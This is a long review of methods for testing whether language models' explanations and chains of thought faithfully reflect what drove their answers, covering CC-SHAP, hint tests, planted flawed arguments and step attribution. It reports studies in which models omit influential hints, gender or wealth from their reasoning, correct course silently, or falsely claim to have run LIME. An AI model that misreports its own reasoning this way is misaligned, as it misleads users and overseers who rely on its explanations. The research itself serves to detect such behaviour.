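Earlier tests of stated explanations had used different models and data, so nobody could tell whether the tests agreed. To find out, Parcalabescu and Frank built the Comparative Consistency Bank, which runs CC-SHAP and seven existing tests on 11 open models (base and chat versions of LLaMA 2, Mistral and Falcon, plus GPT-2) and five tasks, with 100 examples per task.

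One of these tests inserts words into the input and fails an explanation if the prediction changes but the explanation doesn't mention the new words. Another adds a hint, such as a suggested answer, and fails a chain of thought if the model follows the hint but the chain of thought doesn't mention it. Four others corrupt the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. The table gives results for e-SNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Percentages are the share of explanations that a test classified as faithful.

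| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words (post-hoc explanation) | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Added hint (chain of thought) | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Corrupted chain of thought, range over four tests | 47–58% | 18–71% | 0–100% |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc explanation | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The base version of LLaMA 2 7B scored from 1% to 65% faithful, depending on the test. The two extremes concern different kinds of explanation, but scores on the tests of chains of thought alone still ranged from 1% to 58%. GPT-2, a small model, hardly ever changes its answer when the researchers add a hint or alter its chain of thought. It therefore scores 100% on the hint test and the test that rewords the reasoning, where a stable answer counts as faithful, and 0% on the other three, where a stable answer counts as unfaithful.

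Average CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.37 to 0.35. The base Mistral model had the lowest score, for its chains of thought on a logic task. GPT-2 had the highest, on a common-sense task where its accuracy was 49% and guessing would give 50%. Chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base versions, but this pattern did not hold for Falcon.

Of the existing tests, CC-SHAP agreed most with the one that inserts words, though the agreement was weak. The correlation between the two was at least 0.10 in 23 of the 55 combinations of model and task, and −0.10 or lower in five. With 100 examples per combination, chance alone would put roughly nine combinations beyond each threshold.

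CC-SHAP took about four minutes per example, while the hint test needs only two runs of the model. Running all the tests for one model on one task took between 6 and 36 hours.

### Whether larger models explain themselves better

Parcalabescu and Frank saw no trend in self-consistency as model size increased from 7 to 40 billion parameters, but wrote that they could not rule one out. They compared at most two model sizes from any one family, which is limited evidence for identifying a trend.

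Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They inserted words into the inputs and recorded whether each one changed the prediction and whether the explanation mentioned it. In one case, adding "grayish" before "building" changed a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's prediction from "neutral" (99.8%) to "entailment" (93.8%), but its explanation did not mention the word.

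A measure that counts only mentions of influential words gives a perfect score to a model that repeats its whole input as an explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore use measures that also penalise mentions of words that made no difference. One is the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentions it. This correlation is sensitive to how rare influential words are, and randomly inserted words rarely change a prediction. For a second measure, they therefore ask the model for both brief and thorough explanations and score how well the mentions separate influential words from the rest. On all their measures, larger models within a family were more faithful.

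*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own prediction would change. Their success rate also rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.87. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size across six Qwen 3 models and an upward trend in Gemma 3, but no clear trend among proprietary models. They suggest that the relationship no longer holds once a model passes a modest level of capability. That would fit most of these results, but none of the larger studies used CC-SHAP, so the metric could also explain the lack of a trend in the bank.

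### Must an answer and its explanation use the same inputs?

Parcalabescu and Frank write that their own metric, CC-SHAP, like earlier tests, measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness, and that "the quest for true faithfulness metrics remains open". They compare the existing tests to a police officer questioning a suspect. Even if the suspect's answers have been consistent so far, the next question might expose a contradiction, so a verdict of "faithful" can only be provisional. They would prefer something closer to a lie detector, which picks up signals that are harder to suppress.

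"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" presents CC-SHAP as a small step toward measuring faithfulness because it compares how the input contributed to the model's answer and to its explanation. The step is probably smaller than the paper suggests. CC-SHAP computes Shapley scores by masking parts of the input and measuring the output probabilities, so it doesn't examine the network's weights any more than the other tests do. It doesn't need specially written edits, but it still edits the input when it masks tokens.

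Their case for CC-SHAP also rests on the premise that an explanation can be faithful only if the input tokens contribute similarly to it and to the answer. The loan prompt provides a counterexample. Suppose sentence C now states that the applicant reads only Spanish. The model approves the loan because of A and B, as before, and correctly gives those two reasons in ten Spanish words. Without C it would have written in English, so all ten words depend on C. Suppose four depend on C alone, two on A and C together, and four on B and C together. A word that appears only when two sentences are both present gives each a share of one half, so the average shares are 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.7 for C. The score is again 0.27, although this explanation is faithful.

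An unfaithful explanation can get a nearly perfect CC-SHAP score. Suppose the model writes that it approved the loan *despite* the repayment record and the income, and suppose this wording depends equally on A and B. The explanation's shares are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and CC-SHAP is 0.99. The words "record" and "income" appear because sentences A and B are in the prompt, regardless of what the model claims about them.

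Copying the input also scores fairly well here. If the three sentences are equally long and the model repeats them, each gets a share of one third, and the output scores 0.81 even though it gives no reason.

The premise doesn't always hold, so a low score doesn't establish that an explanation is unfaithful. The premise could still hold often enough to be useful, but checking that requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known.

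### Newer models and cheaper versions

Later users of CC-SHAP have mostly dropped its inventors' caution. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, use it as one of two faithfulness metrics for written explanations. They studied six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, under quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. Faithfulness fell by up to 3.9%, and it fell less in larger models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) adapts CC-SHAP to emails that a model labels as phishing or legitimate. It presents the score as a measure of how well a prediction matches the model's "core reasoning and decision-making processes", which is more than the calculation can support.

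*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, the largest study of this kind, uses LIME and a form of integrated gradients instead of SHAP because SHAP takes too long to compute. The study covers more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations by two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. At four minutes each, scoring that many explanations with CC-SHAP would take over three years on one machine.

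They also compared cosine similarity with Spearman correlation, which uses only the inputs' ranking. The two measures can differ a lot. In the loan example, the sentences rank A, B, C for the answer and C, B, A for the explanation. The Spearman correlation is therefore −1, while the cosine of 0.27 looks like mild agreement. A cosine can be negative only if some of the shares are negative.

The researchers sampled five explanations for each decision. When the larger model answered questions about everyday knowledge and LIME was used for attribution, the average Spearman correlation was 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. The cosine values were nearly the same, at 0.077 and 0.087. Neither measure depended much on whether the model's answer was right.

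The researchers then trained the models to prefer the most consistent explanation over the least consistent one. On the same questions, this raised the larger model's average correlation from 0.18 to 0.21, and the correlation for the worst of five explanations from 0.05 to 0.08, with little change in accuracy. People rated the explanations about equally plausible before and after training, at 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3. Training only on the most consistent explanations lowered the average correlation to 0.11.

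These gains mostly disappeared when models trained with LIME were scored with integrated gradients or KernelSHAP instead. For each of 10,880 questions, the researchers also ranked five explanations with both LIME and integrated gradients. The two rankings had the same top explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but random rankings would produce the same figures. Which explanation looks most consistent therefore seems to depend almost entirely on the attribution method.

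### Changing concepts instead of masking words

Explanations usually mention concepts such as age or income, which may be spread over several words. Matton and colleagues therefore compare the stated and measured influence of concepts. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. With the genders swapped and everything else the same, it still picked the woman, now the older candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

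The method gives each concept two numbers. Its causal effect is the change in the distribution of answers when the concept changes and the rest of the question stays the same:

$$\text{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\big\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\mathcal{C}'$ is the set of alternative values for concept $C$, and $Y$ is the model's answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The second number is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question.

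Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the concepts, write the altered questions and judge which concepts each explanation cited. They collected 50 responses to each version of a question. Because 50 responses give a noisy estimate, they used a statistical model to pool information from similar concepts across the dataset.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model has to pick who is "generally incompetent".

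| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: how often cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: how often cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| **Faithfulness** | **0.72** | | **−0.34** | |

Both models almost always answered that they couldn't tell, saying the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, both often chose the man asking for help, though the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think safety training made the models avoid judging people described by social class, and that the explanations did not mention this. GPT-3.5's explanations also leave out almost all of wealth's influence, but it still scores 0.72 because they correctly cite the one concept with a larger effect.

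With only three concepts, the correlation is fragile. GPT-4o's unpooled figures give −0.50, and the pooling brings this to −0.34.

Across 30 questions on social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, it was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.30 for Claude and 0.34 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 scored highest on both sets even though it is the oldest model, but the uncertainty is large. On the bias questions, the 90% intervals were 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. In one medical case, Claude's explanations never cited the patient's mental state, which had the largest effect on its answers (0.32), but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

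The bake-sale question needs seven versions, the original and six edits, because the researchers both removed and swapped each of the three concepts. At 50 responses per version, that one question takes 350 responses, not counting GPT-4o's work. The researchers say they used only 30 questions per dataset because of cost.

The causal effect is a leave-one-out score for concepts, so it has the same problem with redundancy. An explanation that correctly cites two redundant symptoms would get a lower faithfulness score. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

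### Asking the model for the scores

A model can also produce the attribution itself, which takes less computation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as two listings for one camera. The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Each model gave its decision, a score for every field or word, and an edited pair of records that should reverse the decision.

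The researchers removed the top-scored items in stages and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve, where lower is better. The models' own scores gave areas of 0.13 to 0.32. Two conventional attribution methods, CERTA and LEMON, had areas below 0.1. Both alter the records and query the model again, and LEMON is a version of LIME. The study did not include SHAP.

When the models proposed edits to whole fields, those edits reversed the decision 63 to 81% of the time, compared with 82 to 100% for conventional or hybrid methods. CERTA scored 100%, as expected, because it searches for changes already found to reverse the decision. The removal test also suits methods that work by altering inputs.

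The models' scores also varied with the style of prompt. Each model's rankings of the fields under different prompts usually agreed only weakly for Claude and Llama, with correlations between 0 and 0.5. ChatGPT-5's correlations averaged about 0.6.

Teofili and colleagues then asked each model how it had calculated its scores, collecting 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and wrote out the formulas, although in some replies it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb that gives positive scores to fields that differ and negative scores to fields that match, and said it had not run the full LIME algorithm. Llama's account changed from one record to the next.

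Still, the models' scores were good enough to narrow the search. The researchers' hybrid method, Ellmer, collects the model's own scores under three styles of prompt, keeps the items that appear most often near the top, and runs a conventional method only on those. Its results were close to those of the conventional methods and took between a tenth and a hundredth of the tokens, though the saving given in the paper's abstract is only up to tenfold. The same shortlist might make SHAP practical. Ellmer starts with five words, which have 32 subsets, so computing their exact Shapley scores would take 32 runs. This would still miss any influential word that the model failed to list.

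### SHAP and language models on classroom transcripts

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compares SHAP with language models' own choices of the sentences that mattered most to their ratings. Each model read transcripts of maths lessons and rated the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. The researchers used SHAP to measure how much each sentence contributed to the ratings of eight smaller models, which had been fine-tuned on 4,775 transcript segments. Nine larger language models gave ratings from a prompt and listed the ten sentences that mattered most. On 1,230 further segments, the researchers deleted each model's top ten sentences one at a time and had the same model rate the transcript again.

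SHAP and the language models chose very different sentences. The average overlap between their top tens, measured as shared sentences divided by all distinct sentences chosen, was 0.085, which means that they typically shared between one and two of their ten sentences. The rank correlation was 0.062. The table shows the average change in rating per deleted sentence for six of the models.

| Model | Source of ranking | Top ten deleted | Random sentences deleted |
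|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP's explanations are substantially more faithful, but their results support this less strongly than the wording suggests. The largest change in ratings came from deleting the sentences that Qwen3 235B itself chose, and the average over all models is 0.018 for SHAP's choices and 0.017 for the language models' choices. The measure also ignores the order in which the ten sentences are deleted. It adds up the successive changes and divides by ten, so only the ratings before and after all ten deletions affect the result. For Qwen3's choices, the total change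 was about 0.39 points on the seven-point scale.

The language models explained their own ratings, while SHAP explained those of the fine-tuned models, which did no better than giving every transcript the same rating (their average error was 0.96 to 1.00 points). Deleting the sentences the language models chose changed the fine-tuned models' ratings less than deleting SHAP's choices did, but the language models had not been asked to explain another model's ratings. The reverse test is better evidence for SHAP. Deleting just the sentence that SHAP ranked first for a fine-tuned model often changed a language model's rating, so SHAP was finding content that mattered to more than one kind of model.

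A direct comparison would compute SHAP scores for Qwen3's own ratings and delete the highest-scoring sentences from Qwen3's input. Scoring a 100-sentence transcript with CC-SHAP's sampling rule would take 201 ratings, whereas Qwen3 can list its ten sentences in a single reply.

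## Measuring which reasoning steps affect the answer

A chain of thought is part of the model's input when it generates the answer, so researchers can test it like a prompt, by changing or removing a step and checking whether the answer changes. If the bank's model rejects an applicant with or without its four sentences about debt, the rejection didn't depend on those sentences.

### Four ways to interfere with the reasoning

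Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests that later work still builds on:

- **Early answering:** they cut the chain of thought after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. If the answer already matches the one after full reasoning, the remaining sentences didn't change it.
- **Added mistakes:** another model rewrote one sentence with an error in it, and the tested model continued from there.
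- **Paraphrasing:** another model reworded the start of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the tested model again continued. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information.
- **Filler tokens:** they replaced the whole chain with strings of dots, to see whether the model benefits merely from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

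The tested model had 175 billion parameters, and its chains of thought averaged four sentences. The table gives results for five of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, wherever the researchers cut or corrupted the reasoning, and a score of 1 means it always changed.

| Questions | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
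|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On the easy science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so cutting the reasoning rarely changed its answer. On the logic questions, reasoning changed many answers but hardly raised accuracy. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against the idea that this model's gains came from information hidden in the wording. Filler tokens gave no improvement, which is evidence against extra computation as the explanation.

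On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues describe the larger model's reasoning as less faithful, but they acknowledge that reasoning can come after the conclusion and still be faithful. For example, a capable model may work out a sum internally and then write down the same working. Early answering would show that the written working had no effect on the answer, even though it was an accurate account.

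In 2023, Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the reasoning, for example by arranging its worked examples to favour a particular answer. The models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons. This hint test can detect reasoning that leaves out a cause of the answer, which early answering can't.

### Hints in reasoning models

Both sets of tests predate reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement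 learning led models to use hints more, their chains still mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and six times with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, and then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged depending on the hint.

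The models acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters active for each token explained only about 7% of the variation in these rates. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its result in the 2025 study. Young suggests that the difference is due to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

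The choice of judge also mattered a lot. A second procedure passed any chain that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
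| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the highest rate under the keyword check but the second-lowest under Claude Sonnet 4's judgments. A chain that mentions the professor but then argues from chemistry passes the keyword check, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the argument relied on the professor. Young's conclusion that models are least open about social pressure therefore depends on the stricter reading. The lowest rate is for the "chose this before" hint, where only 650 of nearly 6,000 runs changed to the hinted answer. Chance switches may make up more of that group, which would lower the rate because a model has no reason to attribute them to the hint.

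Young also searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for keywords. About 87.5% of influenced cases mentioned the hint in the reasoning, but only 28.6% did so in the reply. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who sees only the reply won't learn about the hint.

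Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure of 20.7%, from 1,908 trials with 11 models. This measure differs because it also includes trials in which the hint had no effect. In those trials, a model that doesn't mention the hint hasn't left out a cause of its answer. When Mehta told the models to look for hints and report them, they did so every time, but they also reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that had none. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points.

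After the ordinary trials, Mehta asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, and 99.4% said yes. He concludes that they see hints and choose not to report them. But the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The researchers take chains that fail the hint test, replace each with three dots, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the reasoning contributed to the answer. In the loan example, the sentences about debt may have mattered even if the postcode was decisive, but the chain would still have left out the postcode.

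### Planting a flawed argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, developed a larger version of the added-mistakes test. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for each of 8,499 problems, and 7,186 survived screening. The test places the argument at the start of a model's own reasoning and lets the model continue. To pass, a model has to meet two conditions:

- **Stance consistency:** its reasoning, explanation and answer support the same conclusion, or it says explicitly why it changed its mind. This applies both with and without the planted argument.
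- **Causal influence:** the planted argument changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer.

The test uses only cases in which the planted argument contradicts the model's original conclusion. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of these cases failed. Qwen3-32B passed most often, at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small least often, at 26.1%. The average pass rate was 24.2% for writing code, 28.1% for mathematics and 70.2% for legal decisions.

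Han and colleagues found that most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument. Some models made silent corrections, in which they started from the flawed argument, dropped it without comment and gave their usual answer. The written steps would then mislead a reader about where the answer came from.

However, a model that behaves well can also fail under this definition. Suppose the bank's model reads a planted claim that 900 is 35% of 2,000, points out that the correct figure is 45%, and rejects the applicant as before. Its reasoning is consistent, but its conclusion and answer stay the same, so it fails on causal influence. Since a model must change its position to pass, high scores may partly reflect how easily a model is misled, and low scores in mathematics may partly reflect how easy the errors are to spot.

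The findings on training are ambiguous in the same way. When developers added reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, the pass rate fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers without rewarding coherent reasoning weakens the connection between reasoning and answers. Rewarding only the answers could also teach models to recover from bad premises.

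### From whole chains to single steps

These tests mostly judge a chain of thought as a whole, while attribution scores each step. Early answering already provides a simple version of this, in which a step's score is the change in the probability of the answer when that step is added to the previous ones. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses this approach to find where a reasoning model settles on its final answer. It labels each sentence by whether stopping the model there would produce no confident answer, a confident answer that later changes, or the final answer.

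Leo Gao applied Shapley's formula to chains of thought in a 2023 post, *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*. A commenter objected that Shapley values assume the players can arrive in any order, whereas order matters in language. Keeping the steps in each subset in their written order answers part of this objection, but many subsets still contain a conclusion without its premises, which is harder to address.

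*SPRM* (2026) averages only over orders consistent with time. If every step must follow all the earlier ones, only one order remains, and the Shapley average reduces to the step-by-step changes from early answering.

The choice matters when a model checks its work. Suppose the bank rejects applicants whose repayments exceed 40% of income, and an applicant has repayments of £900 and an income of £2,000. The model first writes that the repayments are 45% of income, and then that 40% of income is £800, which is less than £900. The probability of "reject" is 0.50 with neither step and 0.95 with either or both.

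| Step | Early answering | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First calculation | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Second calculation | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |

Both steps are sound reasoning. Leave-one-out misses both, as it does with any redundant inputs, while early answering credits only the first.

### Removing a step and keeping the rest

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score how much each step contributed to every later step, as well as to the answer. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and the output into units such as sentences. It removes one unit, keeps all the others exactly as written, and measures how likely the model now finds each later unit. It then fits a linear model to the results. In the basic version, if the fit has no extra penalty term, the score of step $\tau$ for a later step $t$ is

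$$\beta_{\tau,t}=\ell(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})-\ell(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}\text{ without }y_\tau),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ contains the steps before $t$, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in step $t$. This is a leave-one-out score. Each removal needs only one run of the model and gives scores for all the later steps at once, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of units. Nothing has to be regenerated, which would be far more expensive.

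Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters and five datasets. They removed the highest-scoring earlier units, up to 20% of the total, and measured how far the log-probability of each later unit fell. AttriCoT beat the closest existing method in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. That method, from *Thought Anchors* (2025), masks sentences and measures the change in the model's whole distribution over next tokens. On the school mathematics questions in GSM8K, AttriCoT led the better of two versions of that method by 3 to 19%. Its scores were also 1.8 to 2.5 times as high as those from asking the models to rank the units.

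The test somewhat favours AttriCoT because both use deletion and measure log-probability. A second version of AttriCoT, which also removes random pairs of units, took twice as much computation and improved the results only slightly. Wei and colleagues list the method's use of a linear model and its removal of one unit at a time among its limitations.

The scores also show when a model draws on the question. The prompt's relative influence was high at the start of the reasoning, fell, and then rose midway through or later. Wei and colleagues interpret the rise as the model checking a possible answer against the question, but they have not yet confirmed this.

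### Shapley scores for worked examples

*SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to score mathematical expressions, such as "2 + 3 = 5", in the worked examples that a prompt supplies, not the steps that the model writes itself. The method removes some of these expressions, leaves the surrounding words in place, and has the model solve a new problem. It avoids running every possible subset of expressions by sampling subsets of each size separately and storing the results for reuse.

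The value function multiplies the model's average log-probability for its answer by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Log-probabilities are never positive, so under the printed formula a correct answer can never score higher than a wrong one, which always scores zero. The paper also calls the quantity logits, which can be positive, so the software may not follow the printed formula.

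Xin and colleagues then count how many expressions in a worked example have a positive average score, and check whether examples with higher counts lead to more accurate answers. They tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt. The average correlation was 0.51 for LLaMA 2, 0.33 for LLaMA 3 and 0.31 for Qwen2.5. The 45 individual correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.82, and 8 were negative. Xin and colleagues call the relationship robust, which seems too strong for results this varied.

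They also altered the highest- and lowest-scoring expressions in two worked examples by removing them, replacing them with dots or introducing errors. Altering the high-scoring expressions nearly always reduced accuracy more than altering the low-scoring ones, which supports the ranking. But many of these changes barely affected accuracy, so a model can apparently learn the general form of a solution from an example with wrong arithmetic.

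### Tracing influence through earlier sentences

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method for measuring how much each part of the prompt influences the answer through the reasoning. CAGE can use any existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on earlier generated sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Then it multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the products.

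Suppose the sentence "repayments are 45% of income" in the model's reasoning depends equally on prompt sentence A, about income, and prompt sentence B, about repayments. The answer depends on the reasoning sentence with weight 0.8 and directly on B with weight 0.2. An attribution that ignores the reasoning assigns 0 to A and 0.2 to B. CAGE assigns 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5) to A and 0.6 (0.2 + 0.4) to B.

Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five attribution methods, none of them SHAP, and compared each with its original version. In the main test, they removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured the area under the deletion curve. The CAGE versions did better in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, one of multi-step questions and one of requests to list facts, by 11% on average. They also did better in all 40 comparisons on a set of mathematics problems, by 16% on average.

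The 40 wins are not fully independent, because they come from combinations of two models, two datasets, five methods and two closely related measures. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. More importantly, the researchers deleted only prompt sentences, so the results support CAGE's final ranking of the prompt but don't directly test its scores for how much one reasoning step influences another.

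A second test added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and measured how evenly the scores covered the relevant sentences. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%.

Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero because the totals become unstable otherwise, and performance fell when they removed this rule. As a result, CAGE can't show that a step made the answer less likely. If the model writes "however, she has never missed a payment" and then rejects the applicant, that sentence may get a score of zero even though it made rejection less likely.

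### Broken text, regenerated text and repeated steps

Deleting a step can damage the text after it. If the model's next sentence is "This exceeds the limit", removing the calculation leaves "this" with nothing to refer to. AttriCoT might then give the calculation a high score partly because the text no longer makes sense. Basu and Chakraborty's comparison with random deletions can help separate the effect of the broken text from the effect of losing the calculation.

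Regenerating everything after the changed step keeps the text coherent. *Thought Anchors* also does this. It replaces a sentence with a newly sampled one, lets the model finish several times, and compares the answers. In two models, sentences containing plans or expressions of uncertainty had more influence than those containing calculations or recalled facts. This may be partly because the model can redo a missing calculation, while a new plan can change all the later reasoning.

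The drawback of regeneration is that resampling one step also resamples every random step after it, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out in applying the method to agents. If the bank's model changes its answer, the cause may be the new step or something different the model happened to write three sentences later. Repeated runs of both the original and the changed version can estimate the average effect, but they can't show which later sentence carried it to the answer.

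*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) alters the model's parameters, rather than the text, to disrupt the computation behind a step. The step's score is the resulting change in the model's confidence in its answer. This avoids broken sentences, but it requires access to the parameters and assumes that the model has formed a prediction of the step before writing it.

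| Method | Keeps the text coherent | Changes one step at a time | Credits repeated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Mostly | Yes, between one cut and the next | Only the first time |
| Added mistakes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Resampling in *Thought Anchors* | Yes | No | Rarely |
| AttriCoT | No | Yes | No |
| Shapley values over steps | No | No, but it averages over many subsets | Yes |
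| CAGE with single-sentence deletion | No | Yes | No |

Shapley values handle repeated reasoning best, but they also require running the model on the most fragmented text. Scoring the two loan calculations fairly means running the model with both removed, and in a long chain many of the subsets would be a few scattered sentences. Treating each paragraph as a single step would make the text less fragmented.

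### Influential steps that give the wrong reason

A step can have a large effect on the answer and still give a false explanation of it. Suppose the applicant's postcode makes the bank's model more likely to write "the debt is too high", and that sentence then leads the model to reject the application. Deleting the sentence would reverse the decision, so every method in the table could correctly give the sentence a high score. None of those scores would show that the model wrote the sentence because of the postcode.

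Hint tests can reveal this kind of omission because the researchers know what they planted, but they can't find a cause that nobody thought to plant. AttriCoT and CAGE help somewhat, since they also score how much each reasoning step depends on each part of the prompt. A strong connection from the postcode to the sentence about debt would be a reason to investigate, though it could be harmless, as it was for the applicant who reads only Spanish. The clerk could change the postcode again, this time checking whether "the debt is too high" still appears in the model's reasoning.

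## Whether faithfulness metrics detect unfaithful explanations

The clerk can check one explanation by changing the postcode. To check a metric, researchers need many explanations that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful, so they can see whether the faithful ones score higher. They have to create such cases, for example by planting the reason for an answer.

### Pairs with a planted reason

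Diagnosticity, which Zhao and Aletras used to judge deletion tests, is the share of faithful–unfaithful pairs that a metric ranks correctly. Chan and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for attributions, and Zaman and Srivastava adapted it to written explanations:

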